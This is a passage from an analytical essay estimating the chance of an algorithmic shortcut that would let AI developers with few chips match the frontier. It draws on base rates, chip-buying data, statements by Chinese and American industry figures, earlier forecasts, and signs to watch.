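r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

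In the models Davidson describes, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below. Researchers usually estimate r from past progress, but much of the past gain in efficiency appeared only because developers used new methods in ever larger training runs. Those gains would be missing with a fixed number of chips, so the historical estimate overstates r.

Davidson argues that the error is probably small, because companies compare each new model with a fairly recent one. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the older methods would take 10^26 FLOP, which suggests an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use the 2026 methods to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. If the older methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller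 model, the true gain is 2.5 times. That lowers the growth rate, and hence r, by about a quarter. The correction would be much larger for long-run estimates, which measure the gain after compute has grown a thousandfold.

A quarter is enough to matter if r is close to 1, and Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to calculate r. The argument concerns progress from a laboratory's own starting point. Such progress would not help a developer with few chips catch up with one that has many, because methods that depend on scale still favour the larger developer.

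### Who would get there first

If the discovery comes from large numbers of AI researchers running experiments, the companies with the most chips are likely to make it. They can run more copies of these researchers and use their best models before anyone else. If the three-month doubling in TasteVal continued, a follower whose models were three to seven months behind would need two to five times as much compute for the same experiments. Renting the leader's public models would reduce that disadvantage if the leader allowed it and did not keep better models for itself.

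A small group has a better chance if, as Byrnes expects, the discovery depends on one idea that needs few experiments. The transformer is a mixed precedent. Its inventors used very little compute, but they worked at Google, which had plenty, and they published the design. OpenAI and other companies then built much larger models with it. Byrnes observes that the people now looking for alternatives to language models also mostly publish their work. If one of them succeeded, developers everywhere could use the method, and those with the most chips could immediately apply it on the largest scale.

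## How the chance of a shortcut is estimated

Governments deciding whether to keep export controls and companies deciding whether to build data centres have to guess how likely a shortcut is. Nobody can calculate the chance properly, so forecasters work from how often similar breakthroughs have happened, what companies spend money on, what researchers in the field expect, and how earlier forecasts turned out.

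### Counting past breakthroughs

A base rate is how often an event has happened in similar circumstances. For rare events, forecasters often start from Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in S of the past T years, then

chance of it next year = (S + 1) ÷ (T + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate above zero for something that has never happened.

As an illustration, take the 12 years from 2012, when deep learning took off, to 2023. If nobody found a shortcut in that time, the chance of one in the next year is 1 in 14. If that year passes without one, the chance becomes 1 in 15, and then 1 in 16. The chance of at least one in three years is

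1 − (13/14 × 14/15 × 15/16) ≈ 19%

Counting the transformer as a shortcut makes S equal to 1, and the answer becomes

1 − (12/14 × 13/15 × 14/16) = 35%

The transformer probably cut the compute needed for a given result more than any other known change. But large training runs gained the most from it, and it did not let anyone with few chips match the frontier. It was therefore not a shortcut in the strict sense, which supports the lower estimate.

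Other choices of period and of what counts as a success are just as defensible, and they change the answer a great deal.

| Period | What counts as a success | Successes | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 | Nothing so far | 0 | 19% |
| 2012–2023 | The transformer | 1 | 35% |
| 2012–2026 | Nothing so far | 0 | 16% |
| 2012–2026 | The transformer and reasoning models | 2 | 42% |
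| 1956–2026 (since the workshop that launched AI as a field) | Nothing so far | 0 | 4% |

The top two rows are in effect forecasts for 2024–2026, a period that is nearly over. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest to a shortcut in those years, but it still trailed the best models by some months. If it doesn't count as a shortcut, the absence of one had a probability of 81% under one estimate and 65% under the other, so it is only weak evidence for choosing between them.

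Even 2012 is not a neutral starting point, because that year three researchers in Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. AlexNet looks more like a shortcut than the transformer does. But Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, advise against counting a success that determined where the period starts, because a period chosen that way is certain to contain a success.

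Sevilla and Erdil also point out that Laplace's rule gives different answers for different units of time. Counting in three-year blocks instead of single years turns 19% and 35% into 17% and 33%. Their corrected formula avoids the problem:

chance of no success in the next t years = (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

It gives 20% and 36% here, so the choice of unit matters much less than the choice of what to count.

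A more serious problem is that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, as *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, explains. Before any observations, it gives such an event a 50% chance of happening in the first year. The post recommends starting instead with a first-year chance based on similar cases. If that chance is 5% for 2012, the estimate for the three years after 2023 falls from 19% to about 9%.

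Automated research, by contrast, raises the estimates. Laplace's rule treats the yearly chance as unknown but constant, and a commenter under the LessWrong post objects that improving technology should make a breakthrough more likely over time. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If researchers everywhere now did two years of searching in one, the next three years would count as six, and the estimates would rise from 19% to 32% and from 35% to 54%. However, the companies with the most chips do much of the extra searching, so many of the breakthroughs would extend their lead.

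AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers a larger set of cases, looking for sudden jumps in 38 trends across technology as a whole. It counted a jump as substantial if it equalled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as large if it equalled at least a hundred. Twenty trends had a substantial jump and 15 had a large one, but only ten events produced large jumps that the researchers considered robust. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) calls the resulting frequency a loose upper bound.

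*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong discussion that draws on this work, puts the chance of a jump at 32% or 42%, depending on how technologies are counted. These figures cover a technology's whole history, while the similar figures from Laplace's rule cover only three years. A jump also need not be a shortcut. Several of the jumps AI Impacts found were in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, where a leading naval power was building bigger ships.

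### What chip buyers do

Companies would presumably buy fewer chips if they expected to need far fewer, but they are buying many more. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion worth of data centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Those commitments are better evidence of future demand than past sales are, because Nvidia loses money on them if demand collapses.

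Its customers are making similar bets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026. TrendForce, a research firm, expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion this year and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Five US companies have pledged $3 trillion, with some commitments running for decades, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. These totals include buildings and power equipment as well as chips.

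How confident does a buyer have to be that no shortcut is coming? Suppose a $40,000 chip will earn $60,000 over its life if none appears and only $12,000 if one does. Buying it pays on average whenever

60,000 × (1 − p) + 12,000 × p > 40,000

where p is the chance of a shortcut. That holds for any p below about 42%. With these invented numbers, a company that thought a shortcut quite likely would still place the order. If it expected better methods to make each chip more valuable, it would buy whatever p was. Chip purchases are therefore good evidence against a near-certain collapse in demand, but weak evidence against a shortcut with a chance of 10% or 20%.

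Most of these chips are also bought for purposes other than frontier training. Companies need them to serve users, and nearly half of Nvidia's data centre revenue came from smaller cloud providers, industry and other businesses. The buyers also don't make their decisions independently. They read the same research on scaling and hire each other's staff, and a company that buys too few chips risks losing customers to the others. If they share a mistaken belief, a trillion dollars of spending adds little evidence for it.

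Chinese purchases are more informative, because developers there have the most to gain from a shortcut. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all placed large orders for the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export controls. ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips to run models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. This partly addresses the objection about serving users, because both companies still wanted the better chips for training.

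DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is better known for saving compute, but he also wanted more of it. CSIS quotes a 2023 interview in which he said the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had always wanted to run larger experiments and so had always tried to deploy as much computing power as it could. The fund went from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019.

Chinese demand for computing power has lasted. Chinese companies were scrambling for it abroad even before the November rental rule, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. After the rule, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. But the Chinese government has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips have around 70% of the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. The government is also urging companies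 to buy Chinese chips, so it is more likely to be protecting domestic chipmakers than acting on confidence that China can do without the computing power.

None of this rules out a recent discovery. A laboratory that found a shortcut last month would still be receiving chips it ordered last year, and it might keep buying more to hide the discovery or to benefit more from the shortcut.

### What people in the field expect

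The best-known estimate from an insider comes from a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20% and called even that very optimistic, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. The translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* gives the same number. The press reported the estimate as "less than 20%", and eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed it to researchers from several companies, although in both transcripts only Lin gives it.

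Lin's 20% is the chance that a Chinese company takes the lead, not the chance of a shortcut. A Chinese company could take the lead without a shortcut if the United States relaxed its controls or China learned to make better chips. American companies might also find a shortcut first or copy it quickly, which could keep a Chinese company from taking the lead. The chance of a shortcut could therefore be higher or lower than 20%.

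Lin's reasons are more useful than the number. Lin put American computing power at 10 to 100 times China's, and said that OpenAI and others devote much of theirs to next-generation research, while Alibaba uses most of its own to serve customers. But Lin also thought scarcity forces engineers to fit algorithms and hardware together in ways that richer companies have little incentive to try, and wondered whether a new model and a new chip could be designed together. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team had asked Lin whether AI models would still be transformers in three years, the time it needed to produce a chip. Lin couldn't say, so the opportunity passed, although models were still transformers three years later.

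At the same event Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), warned that China's success with open models might be misleading. American companies keep most of their models closed, so the gap between the two countries' models might even be widening. But Tang also predicted that a more efficient paradigm would definitely emerge in 2026. Tang argued that returns on extra data and computing power were shrinking, which gives researchers a reason to look for more intelligence per unit of investment. Tang added that universities, which once had about a thousandth of the companies' computing power, now had about a tenth.

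Tang's view has proved partly right over the year. Efficiency improved quickly, but the clearest evidence of this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have plenty of chips. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, thought a Chinese company had quite a high chance of leading. But when the moderator asked who was most likely to lead a new paradigm by 2027, Yao named OpenAI. Yao thinks Chinese teams can quickly reproduce a proven method with few GPUs, but that too few of their researchers take on problems that may have no solution.

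According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told students that there is probably another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. If that gain also grew with compute, it would help OpenAI more than a developer with few chips.

Insiders know about unpublished experiments, so their views are useful, but they also have interests of their own. A Chinese executive who stresses the chip shortage may be hoping for government support, and the Beijing panel ended with the moderator asking for more computing power for young researchers. An American executive who promises breakthroughs may be raising money.

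Prediction markets and forecasting sites avoid some of these conflicts, but their questions closest to this topic are about model architecture. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) is whether transformers will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Thirteen forecasters gave this a 72% chance in October 2024, and by November 2025, 19 forecasters gave it 98%. A similar market on Manifold, *Is attention all you need?*, stood at only 64% in April 2026. It is based on a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, and its traders have argued over whether mixture-of-experts models and hybrids count as transformers.

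Neither figure gives the chance that frontier training will come to need far less compute, because transformers could become much more efficient to train without being replaced, and an architecture that replaced them could need even more chips. Byrnes's guess that brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away is more relevant, since such a system would need very little compute, but it is one person's guess.

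### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about Chinese chips have been both too high and too low. According to the Washington think tank CEPA, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That looks too low, because the figures behind Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger imply that Huawei had sold roughly 900,000 Ascend 910Cs by March 2026.

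Many of Huawei's 910C chips may contain processor dies from Taiwan. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped over two million dies to companies acting as fronts for Huawei, and each 910C needs two. An estimate based only on what Chinese factories could produce would therefore have missed up to a million chips.

McGuire did better by allowing for such surprises. The estimate that Huawei would provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 assumed two million Huawei chips, a deliberately very generous figure. Epoch AI's later figures, with 1.5 million chips, also give about 4%. The generous assumption turned out to be close to the central estimate, but the conclusion held because Nvidia grew so fast. On the same assumptions, Huawei's share falls to 2% in 2027.

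Forecasts have mostly expected China to catch up sooner than it has. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman calculated that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing by 24% a year, compared with 13% for other chips, and that the next generation could be equal if this continued. They also warned that controls on high-bandwidth memory might prevent it. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States would keep its lead in chips. Chinese models came close, but most measures still put them several months behind in 2026.

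Some forecasts are hard to score because labels such as "5 nanometres" are unreliable. Hutcheson (2025) observed in *The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm* that Huawei had reached 5 nanometres a quarter earlier than Hutcheson had predicted in 2023. But Ahmad and Wagner later measured a density closer to 6 nanometres by TSMC's standards. Hutcheson also projected that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining a quarter of a year with each generation.

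Huawei's own plan is less ambitious. Its 1.4-nanometre target for 2031 is three years later than TSMC's, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Even meeting that target would contradict the industry consensus that nobody can mass-produce chips at 5 nanometres or below without extreme ultraviolet machines.

Estimates of how many chips a developer needs have also proved unreliable. After ChatGPT appeared, TrendForce suggested that a company might need more than 30,000 A100s to commercialise a GPT model, Che reported in *Chinese ChatGPT ambitions threatened by lack of advanced AI chips*. DeepSeek later trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The comparison is not quite fair, because commercialising a model includes serving its users, but anyone who took 30,000 as the minimum for building a strong model was badly wrong.

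Forecasters who were too pessimistic about China underestimated workarounds such as front companies, and those who were too optimistic extended short trends past the next bottleneck. Forecasts of a shortcut itself have almost no track record, so no one can tell whether the people who make them are good at it.

### Signs to watch

A new piece of evidence should change an estimate only to the extent that it is likelier with a shortcut than without one:

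odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence with a shortcut ÷ chance without one)

Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that a shortcut exists, or odds of 1 to 9, and a company announces a strong model with a cheap final training run. If such an announcement is twice as likely when a shortcut exists as when none does, the estimate rises to 18%. Suppose instead that several independent laboratories reproduce a frontier result with a tenth of the usual compute, and that this is 30 times as likely when a shortcut exists. The estimate then rises from 10% to 77%. These multipliers are invented, but cheap final runs have become common enough that another one should change the estimate only slightly.

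The table lists developments that would be more informative.

| What to watch | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese base models begun after the rental rule and the crackdown on distillation | They stay three or four months behind on private tests | They fall nine months or more behind |
| Tests of a new training method at several sizes | Its gain shrinks in larger runs, or extra compute stops helping | Its gain grows with compute |
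| The frontier companies' next large runs | Smaller runs keep winning, with less spent on experiments too | Larger runs bring clear improvements |
| Chinese chip production | A top model pretrained entirely on domestic chips, and output growing faster than Nvidia's | Huawei's share of Nvidia's output falls to 2% in 2027 |
| Analogue or photonic hardware | A real device trains a model with billions of parameters, and factories take large orders | Results stay at the size of simulations and toy problems |
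| AI systems as researchers | They find better methods, not just the same ones faster, without more chips for experiments | Progress slows whenever experiment compute stops growing |

Several of these signs could mislead. A small lag might come from smuggled chips, so outsiders would need some account of the developer's total compute, including experiments and any help from stronger models. A model trained on Chinese chips would show that the software works, but Huawei would still have to make enough chips. Frontier companies might also cut spending for unrelated reasons. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Cancelled orders would be stronger evidence of a shortcut if the company's models kept improving and its customers kept using them.

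If the US and Chinese governments both allowed sales of Nvidia's best chips and a leading Chinese laboratory still declined to buy them for training, that would be stronger evidence of a shortcut, because every such laboratory has so far tried to get the advantage these chips give. At present either government can block a purchase, so the lack of an order is weak evidence.
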